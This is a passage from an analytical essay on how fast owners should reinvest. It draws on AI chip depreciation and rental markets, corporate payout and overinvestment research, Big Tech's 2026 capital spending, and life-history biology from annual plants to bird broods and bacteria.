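Full automation would probably favour buying over waiting, at least at first. If a $100,000 robot earned back its cost every six months, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, its owner would have $200,000 after a year, even if the robot was then worth nothing. Someone who had instead put the $100,000 in bonds at 5% would have $105,000. The timing of purchases would matter again once returns fell.

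### How long AI chips stay useful

The companies building data centres have bought enormous quantities of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Nvidia, the main supplier, releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, so one would expect the chips to become obsolete quickly.

GPUs don't wear out quickly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud service retired one Nvidia chip model nine years after its launch and Microsoft's retired another after eight, both for reasons other than chip failure. One research computing centre replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips and 0.82% of its H100s per year, though these rates are based on only six replacements in total. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a failure rate of 9% a year, but Zeoli traces that number to a count of interruptions in a training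 run at Meta. An interruption doesn't always mean a chip must be replaced, since most memory errors on these chips need only a restart.

Older chips also still earn money. The H100, which came out in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, 22% more than a month before, according to data from the trading platform Ornn (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). That was about half the rent of the newer B200. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed new contracts lasting until 2029 for the A100, a 2020 model (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*). At the end of November, H100 rents were still rising from week to week (EconoTimes, 2026, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*).

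Measures of rent disagree, however. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a chip rented out around the clock brings in about $24,000 a year. If the chip cost $40,000, interest is 5% and it loses 30% of its value a year, its annual user cost is $14,000, which leaves $10,000 for electricity, buildings, staff and idle hours. If it loses 50% a year instead, only $2,000 is left. The profit therefore depends largely on the chip's resale value, which is hard to observe.

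Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages. Current rents are only a partial guide to a chip's value, because a buyer also cares about future rents. Lenders also have trouble valuing used chips. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to the AI company xAI, under which the lenders can take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs if the company defaults. The cluster's value to them would depend on how well it has been running and whether the people who know its quirks stay, and lenders can't see either from outside.

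### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, and each year's share is the depreciation charge. The charge on a $40,000 chip is $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits now. The large cloud and AI companies used to assume that servers last three or four years, and most now assume five or six. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry called this practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that chips have an economic life of only two or three years, and estimated that the practice would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

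The companies also disagree about how long their equipment will stay useful. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, and took a charge of about $920 million that included equipment it was retiring early. In the same reporting season, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't think the difference proves that anyone is cheating. In accounting, an asset's useful life is how long a particular company plans to use it, and plans differ. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected sale price from the cost, which narrows the gap in yearly charges. A company that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report the loss. Cooper does think depreciation may be too low in the early years, but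 he blames American accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate the separate parts of an asset over their own lives.

Burry's claim of a two- or three-year life looks too pessimistic given the rents on older chips, but those rents come from a shortage. Nvidia expects supply to stay tight until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, points out that the next generation of chips could ease the shortage and weaken demand for old ones. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal answers this kind of argument by saying that a chip can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment didn't earn enough to justify its cost.

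If an owner spends part of its profits, an error in depreciation changes its real reinvestment rate. The $10,000 chip that loses 30% of its value a year and earns $5,500 has a true income of $2,500 in the first year. A company that spreads the chip's cost evenly over six years charges only $1,667 for depreciation and reports a profit of $3,833. If it pays out a fifth of that, or $767, it believes its reinvestment rate is 0.8, but it has paid out 31% of its true income, so the real rate is 0.69. From the third year on, the depreciation charge exceeds the chip's actual loss of value and the error reverses. However, a company that keeps expanding always owns mostly new chips and can go on overestimating its income for years. A pure reinvestor can't make this mistake, because it pays out nothing however it counts its profits.

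## Outside finance and the pressure to pay out

Who ends up with the wealth depends on the owners' reinvestment rate, which can differ from the company's. If a company pays out a fifth of its profit and its owners invest all their dividends elsewhere, the company's rate is 0.8 but the owners' rate is 1. Conversely, when a company keeps all its profit, a shareholder who wants to spend can sell a few shares each year.

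A company that pays out all its profit can grow faster than one that keeps it all, if it raises enough money from outside investors. Suppose companies A and B each have $100 million of equipment that earns 20% a year. A keeps its whole profit and grows by 20%. B pays out its whole profit, sells $30 million of new shares to buy equipment, and grows by 30%. But if B's founders spend their dividends, they end the year with a 77% stake worth $100 million, while A's founders have $120 million.

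Payouts can also make an owner grow faster. Suppose a company's first $100 million earns 20% a year but anything it adds earns only 4%, while investors can get 10% elsewhere. Leaving out taxes and counting all capital at cost, a sole owner's wealth develops as follows:

| What happens to the profit | Wealth after 10 years | Wealth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps all of it | $340 million | $696 million |
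| The owner takes it out and reinvests all income at 10% | $419 million | $1,245 million |
| The owner takes it out, spends a fifth of all income and reinvests the rest at 10% | $332 million | $832 million |

After about twelve years, the owner in the last row, who spends a fifth of all income, overtakes the one whose company keeps its profit. An owner's wealth here still grows fastest if the owner reinvests everything, but only if the company reinvests nothing.

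### Managers with cash to spare

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers often keep money that shareholders could use better. He defined free cash flow as the cash a company has left after funding every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but managers have reasons to keep it because a bigger company gives them more power, higher pay and more posts to promote people into. Spending retained profit also spares them from having to convince outside investors that a project is worthwhile. Jensen cites a study of twelve large firms whose managers tried to maximise "corporate wealth", the purchasing power at their disposal, rather than the firm's value to its shareholders.

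His main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which made the companies rich but also reduced oil consumption, so the industry needed to shrink. Instead, oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration, although each dollar spent produced an estimated 90 cents of value at most, and less than 60 cents by the lowest estimate. They also bought businesses they didn't understand. Exxon bought a maker of office equipment and Mobil bought a retailer.

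Jensen limits the argument to companies with more cash than their good projects can use. A fast-growing company with very profitable projects has no free cash flow by his definition, and has to keep raising money from investors.

### How owners get the money out

A shareholder can sue to make a company pay dividends. In 1916 Henry Ford, who held 58% of Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends, although it had just earned about $60 million in a year. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of his cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford Motor to pay a dividend of about $19 million, but let it build the plant.

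The Dodges had been making their own cars since 1914, so the dispute was partly about whether the profits would fund Ford's car factory or theirs. Ford received most of the dividend because he owned most of the shares. Later in 1919 he bought out the other shareholders for about $106 million, much of it borrowed, after which no one could sue him for a dividend. American courts have rarely ordered such payouts since and usually leave the decision to directors.

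Takeovers have moved far more money. A bidder can buy a company that wastes its cash, cut the wasteful spending and pay out the savings. Jensen puts the gains to shareholders from three oil mergers of the 1980s at more than $17 billion. The threat of a takeover can be enough to make a company cut spending and pay out cash itself. Phillips and Unocal restructured under such threats, and Arco did so voluntarily. The three companies cut investment and bought back between 25% and 53% of their shares, and their shareholders gained 20% to 35% of market value.

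An activist investor can campaign for payouts after buying only a small stake in a company. In 2013 Carl Icahn bought Apple shares and publicly urged the company, which held nearly $150 billion in cash and securities, to buy back far more stock. In April 2014, Apple raised its buyback programme from $60 billion to $90 billion, though other shareholders had also been asking for more.

Managers can break a promise of future dividends, so Jensen recommended debt. A company that borrows to buy back its shares must pay interest every year, and its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it doesn't. In the studies he cites, share prices rose 2% to 22% over two days when companies announced most kinds of transaction that increased their debt. Interest is tax-deductible, which explains part of the rise, but he points out that prices also rose after some exchanges with no tax effect.

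All these methods limit how much a company can retain, but not how much its owners can reinvest. A pure reinvestor with shares in an oil company would have welcomed the takeovers, because they freed money for better investments.

### Do fast-growing companies reward their shareholders?

If managers overinvest and investors are slow to notice, the shares of companies that invest heavily should do badly later. Titman, Wei and Xie tested this in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004). They compared each American company's capital spending, relative to its sales, with its average over the previous three years. Shares in companies that had sharply raised their spending went on to earn lower returns than shares in similar companies. Consistent with Jensen's theory, the effect was stronger in companies with high cash flow and little debt, and it was significant only in periods when hostile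 takeovers were less common.

Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, used a broader measure, the yearly growth of a company's total assets. They sorted American companies into ten groups by this measure and tracked their share returns. Fu (2014), in *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly*, reports that, after adjustment for risk, shares in the slowest-growing tenth gained 9.1% over the next year, while those in the fastest-growing tenth lost 10.4%. The gap of 19.5 percentage points shrinks to 8.4 when companies are weighted by market value, so small companies account for much of the gap.

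Cooper and colleagues think investors expect past growth to continue for longer than it does. Others blame managers who overinvest because they want to run larger companies. *Asset Growth Effect* offers another explanation, that when investors accept a lower return, companies can raise capital cheaply and more projects become worthwhile. High investment and low later returns then have the same cause, and neither requires anyone to make a mistake.

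Fu found no reliable link between growth and later returns once he subtracted the growth that outsiders had paid for, which makes his explanation the most relevant one for pure reinvestors. The typical company in the fastest-growing group increased its assets by 125% in a year, which hardly any company could do from its own profits. About 84% of the growth came from new debt and new shares, and companies are known to earn poor returns after raising a lot of money. The slow growers looked good partly because the standard database left out the final losses, averaging 38%, of companies that stock exchanges had removed from trading.

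So the evidence against fast growth applies mostly to growth with other people's money, and it may be out of date. *Understanding the Asset Growth Anomaly* reports that the monthly gain from betting on slow-growing companies fell from 0.81% to about zero after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened American accounting rules. Low returns on new shares also don't have to hurt the existing owners. If a company sells shares for more than they are worth, the existing owners gain at the buyers' expense.

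### Why companies that maximise payouts fail

Jensen's argument suggests that investors will weed out companies that keep too much. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a company's earnings vary randomly around a positive average, and the company fails if its capital runs out. They define its profit as the expected value today of everything it will pay out, and prove that a company that maximises this profit is certain to fail in finite time.

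Capital inside the company protects it against losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection and earns less than the one before. Beyond some level, which Dutta and Radner call the barrier, a dollar is worth more to investors as a payout. Investors therefore do best if the company pays out nothing below the barrier and everything above it. Because its capital never rises past the barrier, a long enough run of losses would always bankrupt the company. The risk of such a run in any one year may be tiny, but it doesn't fade as the company ages, so the company eventually goes bankrupt.

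A company that pays out less than it earns on average can build up a reserve that keeps growing. If it starts with capital y, earns m a year on average with variance v, and pays out a constant w that is smaller than m, its chance of surviving for ever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / v)

Suppose a company starts with $50 million and earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million.

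| Yearly payout | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|
| $0 | 92% |
| $5 million | 71% |
| $8 million | 39% |
| $10 million or more | 0% |

A company that never pays out has the best odds of surviving, but its investors get nothing. For this reason, Dutta and Radner define profit by payouts rather than earnings.

More moderate hoarders can still raise money. Suppose a company could make payouts worth $1.50 today for every dollar invested, and investors require only $1.20. A founder who maximises profit gives investors $1.20 and keeps the other 30 cents, while a founder who cares more about survival can leave the 30 cents in the company as a reserve. If each generation of new companies includes some with founders of the second kind, after a long time almost none of the surviving companies will be profit maximisers.

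The result fails if anyone can copy the most productive company instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only profit maximisers. Any delay in copying is enough for the result to hold. Software is easier to copy than a steel mill, so this exception may matter more for AI companies.

The theorem's main limitation for pure reinvestment is that it is about companies, not wealth. A company that fails after thirty years may have paid its owners many times what they put in, and pure reinvestors will have moved that money into other companies. The model also assumes that a company's returns diminish as it grows, because with constant or increasing returns its maximum profit would be either infinite or zero. It therefore leaves out the steady compounding that the simple argument for pure reinvestors depends on.

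It also leaves out takeovers. Dutta and Radner accept that hoarding too much may attract a bidder, though they expect the cost of a takeover fight to protect some hoarders. Few real companies come close to lasting for ever. Of the 20,857 American non-financial stocks in Fu's data since 1968, only 19% were still listed at the end of 2013, although some of the others left through mergers.

### AI companies and other people's money

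Until recently, the largest American technology companies produced far more cash than they could invest. Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Leads Big Tech's AI Spending Surge*, reports that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle has fallen from $213 billion to $33 billion in three years. In company accounts, free cash flow means the cash left after all capital spending, including spending on bad projects. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that capital spending by the first four is expected to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

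The table compares capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it buys equipment. Alphabet's figure comes from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and the others come from *AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026).

| Company | Period | Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow |
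|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 174% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | 121% |
| Microsoft | October to December 2025 | 105% |
| Amazon | Year to March 2026 | about 99% |

These ratios aren't quite reinvestment rates, because some of the spending only replaces old equipment. But a company can't stay above 100% for long without savings or outside money. Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter. It needed the money because it planned another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital spending by December.

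Outside funding will probably keep growing. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That total looks low because the companies expect to spend $720 billion in 2026 alone.

Payouts have fallen unevenly. According to Prior, Oracle's share buybacks fell from $21.6 billion in its 2021 fiscal year to about $200 million in the year to May 2026. Alphabet's fell from $62.2 billion in 2024 to $45.7 billion in 2025. Microsoft still spent $22.3 billion on buybacks and $26.4 billion on dividends in its latest fiscal year. Murugaboopathy and Dogra reported in July 2026 that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had still covered their payouts from free cash flow in their latest full years.

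Investors have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after it reported that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Revenue and adjusted earnings also missed forecasts, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), so spending was not the only reason. Oracle's shares had fallen about 41% for the year by late November 2026.

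If data centres earn more than their cost of capital, these companies have no spare cash by Jensen's definition and are right to cut payouts. If the data centres earn less, the companies are repeating the oil industry's mistake. But the oil companies could waste their own profits for years without asking anyone, while Oracle and Alphabet now have to persuade lenders and new shareholders to keep funding them.

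The investors who provide that money needn't reinvest what they earn from it. A pension fund that buys Alphabet's notes may spend all the interest on pensions. Its reinvestment rate is then zero, even though its money helps Alphabet invest more than it earns.

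## Why organisms do not put everything into reproduction

For more than three billion years, far longer than any market has existed, natural selection has favoured lineages that grow. If putting everything into expansion were always the best way to grow, living things should be doing so by now, but most don't. Oaks keep themselves alive for centuries instead of turning all their energy into acorns, many birds raise fewer chicks than they seem able to, and bacteria often grow more slowly than they can.

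Life-history theory studies how organisms divide their resources among growth, survival and reproduction. It starts from the trade-off that energy used to make eggs can't also be used to repair muscle. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, define reproductive effort as the share of its energy budget that an organism puts into one episode of reproduction.

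Reproductive effort is only part of an organism's reinvestment, because maintaining the body is reinvestment too. Offspring correspond to new machines, and maintenance corresponds to repairs on old ones. A bird that puts 60% of its energy into chicks and 40% into staying alive to breed again is like an owner who spends 60% of gross income on new machines and 40% on repairs. That owner is a pure reinvestor, since nothing is consumed. Evidence from biology therefore bears mainly on how an agent that wants to grow should divide its resources between new productive units and old ones.

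### Cole's paradox

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared annual plants, which set seed once and die, with perennials, which survive and set seed every year. If an annual produces B seeds and all of them live to breed, its numbers multiply by B each year. A perennial that never dies and produces B′ seeds a year multiplies by B′ + 1, because the parent also survives. *Life History Trade-offs* (2020), a classroom exercise, compares an annual that produces 11 seeds with an immortal perennial that produces 10 a year. Ten plants of either kind become 1,210 after two years and about 1.6 million after five.

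*Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) quotes Cole's conclusion that becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size". Producing one extra seed seems much easier than living forever, so the prevalence of perennials was a puzzle.

Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, solved the puzzle by dropping the assumption that every seed survives. Let c be the chance that a seed lives to breed the next year, and P the chance that an adult survives the year. The yearly growth factors are then

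annual: cB

perennial: cB′ + P

and the annual keeps up only if it produces P/c more seeds than the perennial. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Seed survival (c) | Adult survival (P) | Extra seeds an annual needs (P/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole's case | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Meadow | 1% | 80% | 80 |
| Desert | 5% | 10% | 2 |

In the meadow, a perennial with 50 seeds multiplies by 0.01 × 50 + 0.8 = 1.3 a year, and an annual needs 130 seeds to match it. According to notes from Brown University, the rule matches where plants are found, since many desert plants are annuals.

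The rule also applies to businesses. Suppose an established restaurant has a 90% chance of surviving the year and a new one has a 30% chance. An owner who lets an established restaurant fail to open new ones has to open three to break even.

Maintenance matters less when a population is growing fast. For both plants to multiply by λ each year, the annual must produce λ / (λ − P) times as many seeds as the perennial, where P is the share of adult perennials that survive the year. If 80% survive, the annual needs 5 times as many seeds in a population of constant size, 2.6 times as many at λ = 1.3, and only 1.7 times as many at λ = 2. A surviving parent adds only one individual, which matters less when each parent has many surviving offspring. Hughes reports that a later model by Young, which added the time that young take to mature, also found that rapid population growth favours breeding once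 and dying. By the same logic, owners in an economy that doubles every year should care less about repairs than owners do today.

### The shape of the trade-off

Cole's plants either breed once or live on. Most organisms can also choose something in between, and whether they should depends on how quickly survival falls as effort rises. The classroom exercise assumes that an adult's chance of survival is P(1 − E^z), where E is reproductive effort from 0 to 1. If a parent that makes full effort leaves F surviving offspring a year, numbers multiply each year by

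λ = F·E + P(1 − E^z)

When z is large, reproduction hardly harms the parent until effort is near its maximum, but when z is small, even a little reproduction is dangerous. With F = 1.2 and P = 0.9, the best choices are as follows.

| z | Best reproductive effort | Yearly growth factor at that effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.30 |
| 5 | 72% | 1.59 |
| 20 | 87% | 1.89 |

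At z = 2, a lineage whose parents put a third of their resources into survival grows by 30% a year, while one whose parents put everything into offspring grows by 20%. After 20 years, the ratio of the first lineage's size to the second's is about five times what it was at the start.

At z = 0.5, intermediate effort is the worst option. A parent that makes an effort of 25% halves its chance of survival but produces few offspring, so its lineage shrinks by a quarter each year. Once the first bit of reproduction has done most of the damage to its survival, the parent may as well put the rest of its body into reproduction too.

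A straight-line trade-off, as at z = 1, also leads to an extreme. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) explains that when both the benefits and the costs of parental care rise in a straight line, the best effort is either 0% or 100%, unless all levels do equally well, which is unlikely. Models of plant growth give a similar result. According to *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, a plant that can turn energy into either leaves or seeds at fixed rates does best by putting everything into growth, then switching entirely to seeds and dying. The early growth is reinvestment, because a bigger plant collects more energy.

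Few animals take reproduction to this extreme. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez count about 5,000 species known to breed only once, roughly 0.5% of named animal species. The best-known are Pacific salmon such as the sockeye, which swim upriver from the sea, spawn and die. These salmon use more than 70% of their energy reserves to breed, while their relatives that breed repeatedly use less than 60%. A fish is unlikely to manage the long, dangerous migration twice, so it gains little by saving its strength. A mining company likewise has little reason to maintain its diggers if its licence expires next year.

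High effort in breeding doesn't by itself make it worthwhile for an animal to die afterwards. One Antarctic sea star uses up its energy stores while it broods its young and needs two years to recover, yet it breeds again, because adults that have bred seldom die. In antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, all the males die within weeks of a short mating season. Females share nests with the males but can live to breed a second time, so Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute the males' deaths to competition over fertilisation, not to a dangerous environment.

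### How many chicks a bird should raise

In the 1940s the British ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most young. With too many chicks in the nest, the parents can't find enough food and more chicks starve. Suppose the share of chicks that survive to leave the nest is 100% minus 10 percentage points for each chick in the brood. A brood of five then yields 2.5 young, while broods of four and six each yield 2.4, so the birds should lay five eggs. Ricklefs (2000), in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*, criticises Lack for focusing exclusively on food and the success of the nest.

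This focus leaves out the parent's future. In 1966 the American biologist George Williams argued that parents must balance present reproduction against later reproduction. Suppose each young bird that leaves the nest adds 0.2 to a parent's contribution to next year's breeding population, and the parent's own chance of survival is 70% minus 3 percentage points per chick. A brood of five is then worth 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, and a brood of four is worth 0.48 + 0.58 = 1.06. The parent should lay four eggs, one fewer than under Lack's rule.

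Researchers test whether raising more chicks reduces parents' survival by moving chicks between nests and checking which parents are alive the next year. Comparing parents with large and small natural broods would be misleading, because a strong bird on a good territory may lay more eggs and also live longer. Similarly, people who spend the most on cars often save the most too.

*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined 58 estimates from such experiments with 20 from natural broods, covering 30 species. Parents with naturally larger broods survived better. In the experiments, each added chick lowered a parent's odds of survival by about 5%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. It would take a bird's chance of surviving the year from 50% to a little under 49%. The drop in survival was statistically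 significant when the researchers measured the increase relative to the species' usual brood. On that measure, doubling the brood would lower a 50% chance of survival to about 43%.

This drop in survival looks too small to explain why birds don't raise more chicks. In a rough version of Winder and colleagues' calculation, a parent that raises five chicks a year and has a 50% chance of surviving each year raises 10 in its lifetime, on average. If it raised six a year and its chance of survival fell by the estimated amount, it would raise 11.7. The researchers' own projections for realistic species show a smaller gain, and they conclude that birds seem to "under-produce".

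But the calculation doesn't include harm to the chicks. In the example, the gain disappears if crowding lowers each chick's prospects by 15%. Winder and colleagues acknowledge that raising more chicks may affect parents in other ways too, such as by reducing how much they breed later. They cite a few studies that measured several of these effects together and found that the usual brood size was best only when the effects were combined.

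Most experiments also enlarge a brood only once, whereas a life-history strategy applies every year. In one study of jackdaws, parents fared worse when researchers enlarged their broods year after year, though the study had no comparison group whose broods were enlarged only once. McKinnon and colleagues describe an experiment with eastern bluebirds that found a trade-off within one season. Females that received extra food while raising their first brood were more likely to attempt a second, so feeding the first brood had probably kept some of the other females from trying again.

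McKinnon and colleagues' own meta-analysis covers how hard parents work, using 313 estimates from 62 studies of 31 species. Parents worked harder for enlarged broods and less hard for reduced ones, and they responded more strongly to reductions. The curved trade-offs described above could produce this asymmetry. But the theory also predicts that long-lived species, which have more future broods to protect, will be less willing to work harder for extra chicks. The data hardly support this, as adult survival explained little of the difference between species. One possible reason is that a larger brood also changes how much danger from predators the parents perceive.

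The evidence for Williams's trade-off between reproduction and survival is much stronger when comparing species than when comparing members of the same species. Species that produce many young each year tend to live short lives, but within a bird species, parents that raise one chick more or fewer than average seem to do about equally well. If the same is true of owners, markets would select only weakly between those who differ a little in how they divide money between repairs and new machines.

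### Good years and bad years

Even if a parent must produce fewer offspring to survive, its survival can protect its lineage against bad luck. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and drought kills nearly all seedlings in the bad ones. An annual's numbers multiply by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, and a perennial's by 1.8 and 0.8. The annual has the higher average multiplier, 1.6 against 1.3. But over two years the annual's numbers multiply by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it heads for extinction, while the perennial's multiply by 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, which is growth of 20% a year.

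Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average in exchange for less variation. The outcome in the example depends on the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same final result. Frank (2011) warns that the popular claim that selection maximises geometric mean fitness is true only in special cases. The example is one of them because the drought hits every plant at once. If each plant had its own good and bad years, they would average out across a large lineage and the annual would win.

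Variation doesn't always favour survival over reproduction. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez describe one model in which unpredictable deaths among adults, rather than young, favour breeding once. In another, rapid environmental change in one direction also favours it, which makes sense if old individuals are adapted to conditions that no longer exist.

A lineage can also hedge by producing different kinds of individual. When researchers move genetically identical yeast cells from glucose to maltose, a less convenient sugar, some cells start growing again after a few hours. Others stay inactive for the whole experiment, about a day, and recover only when they get glucose back. The inactive cells are the ones that grew faster on glucose.

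George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, calculated which mixture of cells grows fastest in the long run when the food supply keeps switching. In their simulations, the best population never contained more than two types. It is either one type or a mixture of fast growers and cells that recover quickly, depending on how often the food changes and on the curvature of the trade-off between growth and recovery. Cells that put everything into immediate growth can therefore persist in the best mixture even if a population of only such cells would do badly.

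### Bacteria that could grow faster

Researchers can test restraint more directly in bacteria, because they can change how a cell uses its resources and measure the result within days. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* grows quickly on glucose and slowly on the sugar mannose. *Plasticity of growth laws tunes resource allocation strategies in bacteria* (Mukherjee, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the genetic switches controlling how much mannose-processing machinery the cell makes. The altered bacteria grew as fast on mannose as ordinary ones do on glucose, so the chemistry of using mannose does not force ordinary bacteria to grow slowly on it.

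The altered bacteria grew faster but did worse in other ways. Ordinary bacteria that had been growing on mannose could switch to acetate, another food, almost at once, while the altered ones stopped growing for hours. The altered bacteria also survived a week of starvation less well and no longer spread across the dish in swarms. When the team added a signalling molecule that makes cells prepare for other conditions, these abilities improved and growth slowed again.

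Slow growth on mannose came with benefits in the experiment, but Mukherjee and colleagues note that their results don't prove it evolved because of them. The slow growth might partly be a mistake. Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017), in *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, found that in many conditions *E. coli* sets the activity of its food-processing genes at the level that gives the fastest growth, but on several foods it does not. They describe the cell's control system as a rule of thumb that often works and sometimes fails.

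Populations can quickly lose their restraint on growth when it no longer helps them. *Advances in adaptive laboratory evolution applications for Escherichia coli* describes an experiment in which five populations lived on glycerol for 44 days, or about 660 generations, and mutations arose that made them grow faster. With a steady supply of one food, selection favoured faster growth that might be dangerous in other conditions.

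In nature, bacteria often starve between meals, and *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation* argues that fitness depends on the average over the whole cycle of growth and starvation. Suppose two strains start in equal numbers. The fast strain doubles 10 times while food lasts and then halves every day, while the slow strain doubles 8 times and then halves every two days. After a four-day famine, both have grown 64-fold. After a two-day famine, the fast strain is twice as numerous as the slow one, but after a six-day famine it is half as numerous.

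Cells may also face a trade-off between growing fast and using food efficiently. The milk bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* normally gets 2 units of energy from each molecule of glucose, while a slower-growing mutant gets 3. When the two share a flask, the fast strain takes most of the food before the slow one can use it. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* describes experiments that put the cells into separate droplets, each with its own food. The efficient strain then became more common each time the researchers pooled the cells and started again. If cell numbers rise in proportion to energy, the ratio of efficient to fast cells grows by half each round, or about 58-fold in ten rounds.

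This result doesn't hold for all bacteria. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, grew *E. coli* in millions of separate droplets and expected it to evolve a less wasteful way of using sugar, but it still excreted as much acetate as before. Private ownership of a resource can therefore favour efficient use, but only if a more efficient variant is available.

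### What owners can do that organisms can't

All these forms of restraint serve later growth. A perennial holds back resources so that it survives to make seeds next year, and a bacterium that grows slowly on mannose is ready for the next food. The evidence refutes the idea that selection always favours the greatest immediate output, but not the idea that it favours growth. It implies that pure reinvestors should pay for repairs and keep reserves. The reinvestment rate that gives the fastest growth is below 1 if only spending on new machines counts as reinvestment, but it is still 1 if repairs and useful reserves count too. None of these examples suggests that an owner gains by spending a fifth of its income on yachts. Even sexual display, the nearest biological equivalent, serves reproduction.

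A fund that keeps a tenth of its wealth in bonds earning 5% and the rest in machines earning 20% grows by 18.5% in a normal year, instead of the 20% it would earn from machines alone. In return, it has bonds it can sell when machines break down or customers disappear. Reserves like these kept the hoarding companies alive in Dutta and Radner's model.

Owners differ from organisms in ways that mostly make expansion safer for them. One difference is ageing. Williams (1957) found it remarkable that an animal can grow from an egg but can't do the apparently simpler job of maintaining its grown body. The usual explanation is that few animals in the wild live long enough for repairs in old age to matter much to selection. A trust or a company doesn't have to age, because it can replace all its machines and managers. Its P in Charnov and Schaffer's formula can therefore stay close to 1 for much longer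 than a bird's, as long as the institution survives.

An organism also has few ways to store wealth. A salmon can carry only so much fat and can't save the rest for its granddaughters, so energy beyond what its body can use goes into offspring or is wasted. An owner can keep adding to its holdings for as long as they earn a return. A starving bird also can't borrow food and repay it in spring, whereas a company with good prospects can often borrow through a bad year or insure itself against one. The company therefore needs a smaller reserve, though lenders tend to become cautious in the same bad years.

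Markets may also make the trade-off closer to a straight line. A parent bird gets more tired with each chick it feeds, and it can't buy more strength. An owner can buy the tenth machine at about the same price as the first and hire someone else to maintain it. Straight-line trade-offs favour extremes, so an owner with access to good markets has less reason than a bird to choose a point between them.

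## Spending and signals that raise competitive strength

A yacht earns no rent, but it can make its owner richer if it convinces a client or a bank that the owner's business is sound. The birds and bacteria that held back from reproducing kept resources for later growth, whereas a yacht uses resources up, so it can pay for itself only by changing what other people believe. Economists and biologists separately worked out when such spending is convincing. It usually has to be a greater burden for a weak agent than for a strong one.

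### Why a costly signal is believable

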